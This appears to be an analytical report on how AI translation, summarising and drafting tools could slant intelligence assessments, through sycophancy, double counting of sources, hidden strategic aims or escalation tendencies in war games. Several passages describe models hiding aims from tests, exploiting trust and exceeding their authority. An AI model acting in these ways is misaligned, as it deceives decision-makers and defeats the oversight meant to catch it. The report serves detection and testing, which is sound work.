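Summaries can also stretch a finding beyond the people or period it covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A typical change turned a past-tense result about the patients in one trial into a present-tense claim about patients in general. In an intelligence report, the same change would turn "a source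 said he had worked on mobile laboratories" into "the country has mobile laboratories".

For a set of medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad claim were nearly five times higher when AI wrote it than when human experts did. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralising more likely. But summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broadly they generalised. Newer models have since replaced all ten models tested, so the exact rates are out of date.

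Summaries of intercepted speech may also lose signs of the speaker's doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined AI summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that they tended to lose the hesitations of ordinary conversation. If a general says "well, I suppose they might manage it by Friday", a summary is likely to cut the words that express his doubt.

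Models also assign different probabilities to some words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. For "possible", the models averaged about 51 percent and people about 37 percent. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some expressions but not others. People disagree about "possible" too, so the gap is partly due to the word's vagueness. But if an analyst writes "possible" to mean about one chance in three, and a model later changes it to "about even", the assessment describes a greater threat without any new evidence.

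A model that turns "may be advancing" into "is advancing" will probably also turn "may be withdrawing" into "is withdrawing", so the error is not in itself a slant toward war. But agencies watching for an attack collect many more reports about possible threats than about possible retreats. Overstating certainty in both kinds of report would therefore make a country look more dangerous, even if no one had built or trained the model to do that.

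### One source counted five times

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from free AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and included claims that the cited source did not support. Google's Gemini accounted for much of this, with sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent of all answers, and 14 percent lacked important context, with some answers counted in more than one category. Missing context is the closest of these to NSA's omission of contrary reports over Tonkin, but the category covers missing background as well as missing evidence, so the 14 percent figure doesn't measure how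 often a tool drops a report that contradicts the rest.

A tool can cite every report correctly and still mislead analysts if it treats one source as several. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a country has mobile weapons laboratories, or odds of 1 to 4. An informant then reports seeing one. If such a report is three times as likely when the laboratories exist as when they don't, it triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

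Now suppose there are five such reports. If they came from five people who had each seen a laboratory independently, each would triple the odds again:

| Reports counted as independent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Five | 243 to 4 | 98% |

But if one man supplied all five reports, the last four add very little. If he invented the first, he could just as easily have invented the others, so the right answer stays close to 43 percent. Treating just two of his reports as independent is enough to move the assessment from "less likely than not" to "probably", and Curveball supplied about 100.

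Human analysts made this mistake over Iraq without AI. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points to psychological research on "correlation neglect", people's tendency to treat related pieces of evidence as separate. Language models appear to share this tendency. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which repeating a single source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources. It also describes experiments in which several rewordings of one claim changed a model's answer more easily than the same number of distinct documents did. An agent who answers follow-up questions produces that kind of repetition.

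Labelling the reports by source would help, but perhaps not enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. It suggests that a model can recognise that two papers share a trial and still give them too much weight when it judges the evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that warning a model about repetition did not restore its original preferences among sources. However, extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 78 percent in disputes between government and social media sources. The problem therefore looks fixable, provided the tool's buyer knows to ask for such training and prompting.

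### An invented crisis

In the earlier example, a general wants his missile units "in position" by Friday. Before the call, analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that his country will attack this week. Three items then arrive, and AI tools translate and summarise them. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each item should change the odds of an attack, and how much it changes them after a small slant.

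| Item | Faithful version | Effect on odds | Slanted version | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general's call | Gives both meanings of the verb | × 1.5 | Gives only "ready to fire" | × 3 |
| An agent's report that crews are loading missiles | "Reliable on army appointments, but has no access to the base" | × 1.5 | "A reliable source" | × 3 |
| An attaché's report that many of the crews have gone on leave | Included | × 0.5 | Left out | × 1 |
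| **Chance of an attack** | | **22%** | | **69%** |

The faithful versions barely change the analysts' estimate, because the attaché's report roughly cancels out the other two. Any one slanted version alone would raise the estimate only to 36 percent, but all three together raise it to 69 percent.

An AI tool then drafts the key judgment. It should write that the country "may" be preparing to attack if it is given the faithful summaries, but it can write "probably" if it is given the slanted ones. At 69 percent, "probably" is a fair description of the evidence it has. A reviewer who compares the draft with the summaries will find that they agree. To discover what went wrong, the reviewer would have to listen to the call, read the agent's file and find a report that nobody had mentioned.

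Nothing in the slanted versions is made up outright. The verb can mean "ready to fire", the agent is reliable about some things, and every summary has to leave things out. The people in the two historical cases could have defended many of their choices in the same way.

The same method can also lower the estimate. If the tools translated the verb only as "parked", called the agent's report unconfirmed and put the attaché's report first, the estimate could fall to about 11 percent. A government that was about to be attacked might then leave its forces unprepared.

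Ordinary error could also produce the alarming result. If each of the three choices were equally likely to go either way, all three would suggest a threat one time in eight. An investigator studying only this crisis could not rule out bad luck.

### How many cases it takes to find a slant

Suppose testers give a translation tool 100 passages, each of which could equally well be threatening or harmless. A tool with no slant should translate about 50 of them as threatening, and chance will usually keep the count between 40 and 60. A count of 60 therefore barely stands out. An unslanted tool would score 60 or more in about 3 tests out of 100, and a tool slanted enough to translate 60 percent of such passages as threatening would score 60 or less in about half of all tests.

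Larger tests are much better at separating slant from chance. In a test of 1,000 passages, chance will usually move the result by no more than about 30 from the expected 500, so a score of 600 would be clear evidence of a preference. Testers need about 200 passages to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 60 percent preference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and about 800 to detect a 55 percent preference equally reliably.

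Real passages are seldom so evenly balanced between two meanings. Mo and colleagues found that models tend to choose the meaning that is more common in everyday use. In military radio traffic, the threatening meaning of a verb may be the usual one, in which case an unslanted tool might choose it 70 times out of 100. Testers also cannot enlarge the sample by running one passage many times, because if the model always gives the same answer, the repeated runs count as only one test.

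Testers can run the tool on old messages whose meaning later became clear, so that they don't have to guess how many should read as hostile, and count its mistakes in each direction. If an unslanted tool made 20 mistakes, the chance that all of them would make the speaker sound more hostile is about one in a million. The chance that 13 or more would do so is about 13 percent, so 13 hostile mistakes out of 20 would be only weak evidence of slant. The messages would also have to be unpublished, because the model might otherwise have learned the answers in training.

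Testers can also write matched pairs, such as "the brigade may be advancing" and "the brigade may be withdrawing", and have the tool summarise both. If it overstates the certainty of both equally often, it is overconfident, but if it does so only for advances, it is slanted. Testers can detect this slant without knowing what any real brigade did, though they would still not know its cause.

Omissions are harder to count, because testers need to see everything the tool could have included. Hanyok could show how selective NSA's October chronology was only because he had the other 53 reports to compare it with. An agency could run the same comparison on a summarising tool if it kept a record of every report the tool received.

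During a crisis there are far fewer cases to examine, and the decision may depend on three passages. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the translation tool is slanted and chooses the threatening meaning 60 percent of the time. If the tool then gives the threatening meaning in all three passages, the reviewer's suspicion should rise only to about 16 percent. The reviewer will also rarely learn in time whether the translations were right. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting only after the invasion. Agencies can find a slant by testing a tool on hundreds of cases with known answers, but they will rarely find it in a single report.

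## How does telling leaders what they want to hear differ from pursuing a hidden aim?

A test on hundreds of old messages could show that a translation tool favours threatening meanings, but not why. Suppose a tool translates the general's verb as "ready to fire" for a defence secretary who expects an attack. If the tool is matching the secretary's expectations, a sceptical successor would get "parked at the site" from the same recording. If the tool has its own aim that a war would serve, the successor would also get "ready to fire".

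Both tools are misaligned, since nobody intended either to slant translations. But the first tool has no tendency to favour war. It produces whatever its readers are likely to approve of, so its effect on a war decision depends on who reads it.

| | Sycophantic slant | Strategic slant |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training that rewards answers people like | An unintended aim that a particular outcome would serve |
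| Direction | Toward the reader's apparent view | Toward the same outcome, whoever is reading |
| Trigger | Signs of what the reader believes or wants | Signs that the output could affect a decision that bears on the aim |
| Detection | Change the reader's stated views and compare the outputs | Look for a lean that stays the same for different readers, though the system may hide it during tests |
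| Remedy | Rebalance the training data and keep the reader's views out of the tool's input | Replace the model or limit its tasks, and check its output against the originals, since retraining may only hide the aim |

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers often collect human ratings for training by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed such choices collected by Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. Training on such choices therefore rewards both accuracy and agreement with the user.

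Sycophancy has also reached a released product, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of the incident when warning that such behaviour can reinforce users' false beliefs. The withdrawal suggests that a developer can reverse the problem once somebody notices it. Noticing it could take longer in an intelligence agency, because a reader who receives the expected answer has little reason to complain.

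Bhattacharjee's team at Meta counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They first used three large collections of ratings to test whether human raters reward flattery. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers in 35.5 percent of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in a collection of votes by users of a public website and only 1.5 points in one that sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right and deserved agreement.

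These results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters enjoy flattery. But a model could still learn to flatter from ratings that were mostly fair. Suppose an agency's analysts rate a drafting tool's work, and they are right about routine matters nine times out of ten. Drafts that agree with them will usually deserve high marks. The tool may learn that agreement earns high marks, and keep agreeing when the analysts are wrong.

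The choice of raters also matters. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters on the public website preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one. If only enthusiasts for a theory rate an agency's tool, training might therefore make it more sycophantic than if doubters rated it too.

Developers also use AI models to rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such criteria for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained some copies of a small model with criteria that promoted these values and others with criteria that promoted the opposites. The first group wrongly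 agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, and the second 36.9 percent.

A three-point difference is small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. But the difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to three points after 1,000. One of the values with the largest effects was "responsiveness", which intelligence agencies also prize. If an agency defined a responsive report as one that addresses the reader's concerns, it could easily end up rewarding reports that confirm those concerns.

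### Why leaders who expect a threat would get more of it

Information about its reader, such as the reader's duties, past questions and current worries, makes a drafting tool more useful but can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user made little difference.

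The effect was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, so on average the models were no more careful when a mistake would matter more. They also agreed wrongly with 34 percent of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent when the user seemed open to it. This difference appeared before the researchers added any profile, but the messages also differed in other ways. Ray Cline recalled that Lyndon Johnson disliked uncertainty, and a reader like that might get a great deal of agreement from such a tool.

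These were invented users talking to chatbots, and the researchers warn that their figures do not estimate how often sycophancy happens in real use. They also did not ask the models to summarise intelligence. Summaries might be less prone to sycophancy, because the model is given the evidence, or more prone, because the reader can't see what the model left out.

Suppose a defence secretary has said in several meetings that a neighbouring country is preparing for war. An analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the week's intercepts "for the secretary, who is concerned about missile readiness". The tool puts the general's call at the top, chooses the wording "ready to fire", and leaves out the attaché's report that the crews have gone on leave. The secretary is alarmed and asks for more on the missile units. The analyst adds that question to the next request, which gives the tool a stronger sign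 of what the secretary expects, without the secretary using the tool or asking anyone to exaggerate.

A small slant can build up over several weeks. Suppose the true evidence favours neither war nor peace, but each weekly summary multiplies by 1.2 the odds its reader gives to whichever they already lean toward. The invented figures below show how far two readers of the same evidence could move apart.

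| Reader | Chance of war at the start | After ten slanted summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Worried secretary | 30% | 73% |
| Sceptical adviser | 10% | 2% |

If the two compare their reports, they may notice that the same intercepts led to opposite conclusions. They won't notice if the adviser has left or if everyone who receives the reports is already worried.

A government that wanted to avoid a war would get reassuring summaries instead.

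### What a hidden aim would require

A tool needs only a clue about its reader to slant its output toward what that reader wants to hear. To slant its output toward a hidden goal, it needs a lasting aim, knowledge of where the output goes and a reason to hide the aim.

A hidden aim has to persist from one request to the next. Many AI tools keep no memory of earlier requests, but they could still have a lasting aim, because training could build the same tendency into every copy of a model. For instance, a model might learn to favour outcomes in which people rely on it more. A long military crisis could serve that aim, even though nobody had trained the model to favour war. A habit of dramatic wording would not count as a hidden aim, because the model would write that way whether or not it affected any decision.

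The system must also have some information about where its output is going. A tool that translates isolated sentences may be unable to tell a live intercept from a line in a novel. But if an analyst asks a tool to draft a key judgment on missile readiness for the president, the request reveals the reader, the subject and the likely use. Agencies could withhold some of this information from translation tools with little downside, but they could hardly withhold it from a drafting tool, which has to write for a particular reader.

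A system would probably reveal its aim in ordinary testing unless it had a reason to hide it. One reason could be that developers retrain or withdraw models that openly favour one side, so a model that kept its slant small would have more chance to affect later decisions. This would influence the model's behaviour only if it had enough information about its own situation and enough skill to judge which slants people overlook.

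Determining whether any current model meets all three conditions requires evidence from tests and incidents, because a slanted report alone could also come from ordinary error or sycophancy.

### The same evidence for different readers

An agency can distinguish slant meant to please leaders from slant that serves a hidden aim by giving a tool the same evidence several times and changing only the description of the reader. In one version the reader expects an attack, in another the reader doubts that one is coming, and a third leaves out the reader's views. Testers then count how often the tool interprets the evidence as a threat in each version.

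The table gives invented results for 1,000 passages that could equally well be threatening or harmless. With that many passages, a difference of 100 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Tool | Reader expects an attack | No stated view | Reader doubts an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Sycophantic slant | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Strategic slant toward war | 600 | 600 | 600 |
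| Both kinds of slant | 700 | 600 | 500 |

The last row shows why testers need all three versions. If they used only the sceptical reader, a tool with both kinds of slant would look balanced, because the two would cancel out.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have shown that a test of this general form is practical. They kept each message fixed and varied the profile or conversation that came before it. An AI grader scored the answers and matched the majority of human raters on 92 percent of 299 trial items. When the researchers put a long technical conversation between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell from 7 points to less than 4. Testers should therefore put the reader's views where the agency's own system would put them, or they may underestimate the sycophancy.

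A steady lean toward war would still not prove that a tool has a hidden aim. The model might have learned from years of news coverage to portray a certain country's army as a threat. To distinguish the two, testers could also change the stated use of the output, asking the tool to translate the same passage once for a language class and once for the president. A bias learned from the news should appear in both translations, while a strategic slant should be stronger in the president's, where it could affect a decision.

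However, a capable system might recognise the test. The evidence may look too neat or concern a crisis that the system read about in training, and the system could infer from the label "language class" that no decision depends on its translation. A system with a hidden aim could then translate fairly until it handled real intercepts. It could also imitate sycophancy by slanting reports only for readers who are nearly persuaded, or agree with its readers on small matters so that they trusted it on a large one.

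A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its tool has a hidden aim. Its test flags 80 percent of tools that have a hidden aim and don't recognise the test, and wrongly flags 5 percent of tools that have no hidden aim. If the tool passes and could not have recognised the test, the agency should lower its estimate to about 1 percent. If any tool with a hidden aim would certainly recognise the test, a pass should leave the estimate at about 5 percent. Agencies could make the test harder to recognise by copying real requests on an ordinary working day and changing only the description of the reader.

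### Tampering by outsiders or insiders

People can also slant an AI tool on purpose by altering the model, its instructions, its training data or the reports it reads. The result could look like strategic slant, since it would lean the same way for every reader, but the aim would belong to a foreign government or a disloyal employee. Agencies would treat it as a security breach, finding the intruder and restoring clean copies, because retraining the model would be pointless if someone could alter it again. In November, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter had confirmed a breach of an unclassified system used by the two agencies. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) does not name the system but says it was used to analyse open-source intelligence. It cites a source who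 said that the exposure was limited and the hackers had not reached any classified networks. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed who was responsible (*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, The Straits Times, 2026). Starks describes exposed information and a disruption but does not report that anyone altered data or a model, so the incident is evidence of access rather than tampering. But an intruder who could change the open-source material that a tool like Osiris reads might change what it reports without altering the model.

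### Which danger is nearer, and which is worse

On present evidence, sycophancy is the more immediate danger. Researchers have measured it in many models, one developer had to withdraw an update because of it, and it requires no hidden aim. Conditions in government also encourage it, because senior officials have known views and their staff want to be responsive. But it varies so much between models that an agency could avoid much of it by testing models before buying one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest leaving user profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. Officials' views could be left out of translation tasks too, since they aren't needed to translate a text.

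The main argument that strategic slant would be worse is that it would be harder to correct. Developers can reduce sycophancy by rewarding a model for contradicting readers who are wrong, then check whether it does so with new readers and new questions. If a model has a hidden aim, training can penalise only the slants that testers find. That training might remove the aim, or it might leave the aim in place and make the remaining slants subtler, and the test results could look the same either way. A strategic slant would also persist through several presidencies, whereas a sycophantic tool's reports would shift to suit each new president.

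Sycophancy can also be hard to correct, although for human reasons. Paul Pillar thought that managers before the Iraq war didn't want to give policymakers unwelcome papers. Managers like that would be slow to order a test of a tool whose reports their superiors admired. A sycophantic tool would also do the most harm when leaders lean toward war but could still be swayed. Strategic slant could cause more harm over time, but how much weight to give it depends on how likely it is, and we can't judge that by comparing it with sycophancy.

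An agency can test its tools without waiting for an answer, and it has good reason to. Shortly before a war, most senior readers may expect a threat, so a sycophantic tool and a tool that favours war would both give them alarming reports. The agency could not tell the two apart from their daily output. It would need to have already tried the tool on sceptical readers, or to quickly invent some to test it with.

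## What do tests and incidents show about the aims and leanings of current models?

In tests, researchers have produced some elements of strategic slant, usually on purpose. They have used narrow training to make models broadly harmful, and have seen models bluff in war games that allowed it. They have not found a model with a stable aim of its own that a war would serve, though few have looked for one.

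A model can also have a leaning without having an aim. It might recommend force more readily than people would, or treat one country as more suspect than another, without working toward any outcome. There is much more evidence about leanings than about aims, but most of it comes from models that were choosing what a country should do, which translation and summarising tools don't do.

### Harmful side effects of narrow training

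Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. An intelligence agency might fine-tune a model on its old reports so that it writes drafts in the house style. But Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can lead it to behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

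*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56 to 46 percent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by "steering" it, which meant pushing its internal activity, as it wrote, toward the pattern associated with honesty in the original model. Two versions of the repair raised the honesty score to between 75 and 79 percent. The repaired model still gave misaligned answers 21 to 24 percent of the time, but an agency that tested only its honesty would have judged it better than the original.

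Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe models that go wrong on some questions much more than on others after the same fine-tuning. They could partly predict the worst-affected questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned drafting tool might therefore behave well on trade and badly on missiles, and a test on trade would miss the problem.

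This is evidence that unintended behaviour can spread beyond what a model was trained to do, but weak evidence for a hidden aim. The researchers chose bad training data on purpose, and the resulting models gave harmful answers on many subjects with no sign of working toward one result. An office would also stop using a tool within a week if it misbehaved in four answers out of ten.

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators also published tests in which models worked against their developers or employers in staged situations, or held a hidden objective that researchers had planted. The tests with planted objectives show that a model can hold a hidden objective, but not how often one would arise by accident. In the staged situations, researchers didn't plant an aim, but they did design the situations to give the models a reason to misbehave, which limits what those tests show.

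In 2026 some models exceeded their authority in incidents that nobody had staged. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

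These events make it hard to assume that a capable model will do only what its users have authorised. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would slant its reports. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task is still working on the task somebody gave it, and no model in these incidents slanted a report to lead its reader to a particular decision.

### Models playing national leaders

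In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested older models for escalation in a war game. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran the game ten times for each model and starting situation.

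Even when the game began without a conflict, all five models escalated at first. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and no model's score fell significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.2 percent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 percent of its actions. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

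Newer models have replaced all five, and a military would be unlikely to use GPT-4-Base to advise commanders. Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may favor escalation because they learn from academic writing on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they wind down. They did not test this explanation, but it could still apply to newer models.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users could prevent much of the problem. They reran the peaceful starting scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Turning down the setting that controls how random the model's output is cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Separately, adding fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent. The countries still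 escalated somewhat over the two weeks, and one small model may not represent other models.

If a 50-word instruction can make a model more peaceful, another of the same length can presumably make it more warlike. And the instruction that helped in the game would bias an intelligence tool toward reasons for calm when it is supposed to assess whether an attack is coming.

More recent models went further in a more elaborate game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers to show which was more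 extreme.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both full nuclear wars counted for GPT-5.2 were caused by Payne's programmed accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

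Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return to its starting position, which it did in about 7 percent of its choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. If the deadlines caused this difference, that would be alarming for anyone planning to consult a model in the last hours of a crisis. But Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The number of games was also small, and each game had to produce a winner, which gives a player little reason to compromise.

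In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. Once a game reached the nuclear level, most of Claude's actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne reads this as deliberately building trust in order to exploit it. A patient system with a hidden aim might slant intelligence the same way, by being accurate on small matters and misleading on a large one. But the rules allowed bluffing, and Claude's aim came from the game. Payne's reading also relies on the reasoning the models wrote out, which may not be what produced their choices. The games are evidence that a model can follow such a strategy when somebody gives it a reason to, but not that it would have a reason of its own.

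### How the country and the wording change the advice

War games are slow to run, and their results depend on earlier turns. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI used multiple-choice questions instead. For the first of their two tests, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios and asked seven models more than 66,000 questions, made by varying the country names in those scenarios.

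In the scenarios about escalation, the advice depended on the country receiving it. When the models could recommend only force or no force, three of them (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None did so for China, India or Russia.

The advice also depended on the options offered. Gemini looked like one of the more aggressive models when it had only two options. But when scenarios included threatening force as a middle option, Gemini chose it most of the time and no longer looked like one of the more aggressive models. A staff officer who asks a model "should we strike or not?" may therefore get a more warlike answer than one who asks what the options are.

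The second test concerned nuclear weapons and used newer models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. They asked every version of every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use a nuclear weapon made up less than 2 percent of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

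Country names affected the advice in this test too, but in a different pattern. On average the models recommended a nuclear option to North Korea 31 percent of the time, to Pakistan 20 percent and to the United States 10 percent, the lowest of the nine states. In the first test the United States had been among the countries most often advised to use force. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different models and different options, but the first test would not have predicted how the models in the second would advise the United States.

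Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a model that ignored countries' nuclear policies would be a poor adviser. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Alarming language had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences stating that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

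The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13 percent. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended actual nuclear use most often.

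Because of this inconsistency, people in a large organisation can hear about threats disproportionately often even if the model does not lean toward them. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of every five runs, an officer who asks once will probably not see that answer. But if five officers ask separately, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them will see it, and an alarming answer is the one most likely to be passed around the office.

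The second test gives little support for ranking models from dovish to hawkish. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of answers, more than any other model, yet it also advised against cooperating with arms-control agreements 69 percent of the time. The 69 percent figure may be misleading, because the original questions did not offer the option of cooperating on conditions. When models were allowed to answer "none of the above" in a small sample of questions, more than half of the arms-control answers did so, and all of those proposed conditional cooperation.

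Neither test included human experts, so the results can't show whether the models escalate more than people would. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models responded to a US–China crisis significantly more aggressively than national security experts did.

### From choosing actions to describing evidence

In all of these tests, a model recommended or chose an action, but most intelligence tools do other work. An AI system playing the president in a war game decides whether to bomb a foreign general's missile base, while one translating the general's phone call decides whether his verb meant "parked at the site" or "ready to fire". How readily a model bombs the base may not predict whether it translates the verb correctly.

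The escalation results apply most directly to systems that propose responses, such as Maven. Jensen and colleagues worry that planning tools that so readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. The few studies in which models judged a situation without choosing a response are better evidence about tools that describe the world.

One example comes from Payne's war game, where each model had to forecast its opponent's next move before acting, which is close to an analyst's work. The notable errors were underestimates of the opponent's aggression. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to make this mistake. In two games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 struck it with nuclear weapons. In one of these, Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's bluffs might be cover for a real attack, but it still predicted something milder. The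 models escalated quickly as players but could underestimate the threat as forecasters. An intelligence tool with that combination would be more likely to miss an attack than to report a false one.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 11 moments around the start of the war with Iran, between 27 February and 6 March 2026, giving them only the news available at each moment. The events came after the models' training had ended, so the models could not rely on memory of what happened. At first the models tended to predict rapid containment. As the fighting spread, they shifted toward predicting a longer and more entrenched conflict. They were more reliable on economics and supplies than on politics involving many governments.

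If this shows a lean, it is toward calm. But many human commentators may also have expected a short war, and the study was published on 18 March, before anyone knew how the war would end. It covers only one conflict, and the models worked from published news, which is very different from the intercepts that intelligence analysts use.

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of whether AI-written intelligence assessments inflate threats, though an agency may have made one in secret. The closest research tests whether models judge the same material differently when the names in it change. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that models rate an identical policy differently depending on which states or blocs support it, and that Gemini rated even economic policies much lower when they had certain backers.

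Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, used a task closer to an analyst's job. He gave four AI agents 843 invented records (historical cases, expert assessments and military simulations) and asked whether an attacker had a better than even chance of decisive success in 2028. He had built the records so that the true chance was 58 percent, but different ways of weighing them gave different answers. Some agents read about an attack by China on Taiwan, others about an attack by Turkey on Cyprus, and others about an attack involving two unnamed states.

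The agents generally gave the attacker better odds when it was identified as Turkey than when it was identified as China. They had also favoured Turkey when Yang asked them beforehand, without providing any data, which attack was more likely to succeed. Their prior opinions had influenced what looked like an analysis of the evidence. In this case the effect would have made a Chinese attack look less likely to succeed, which could reassure Taiwan's friends or leave them unprepared.

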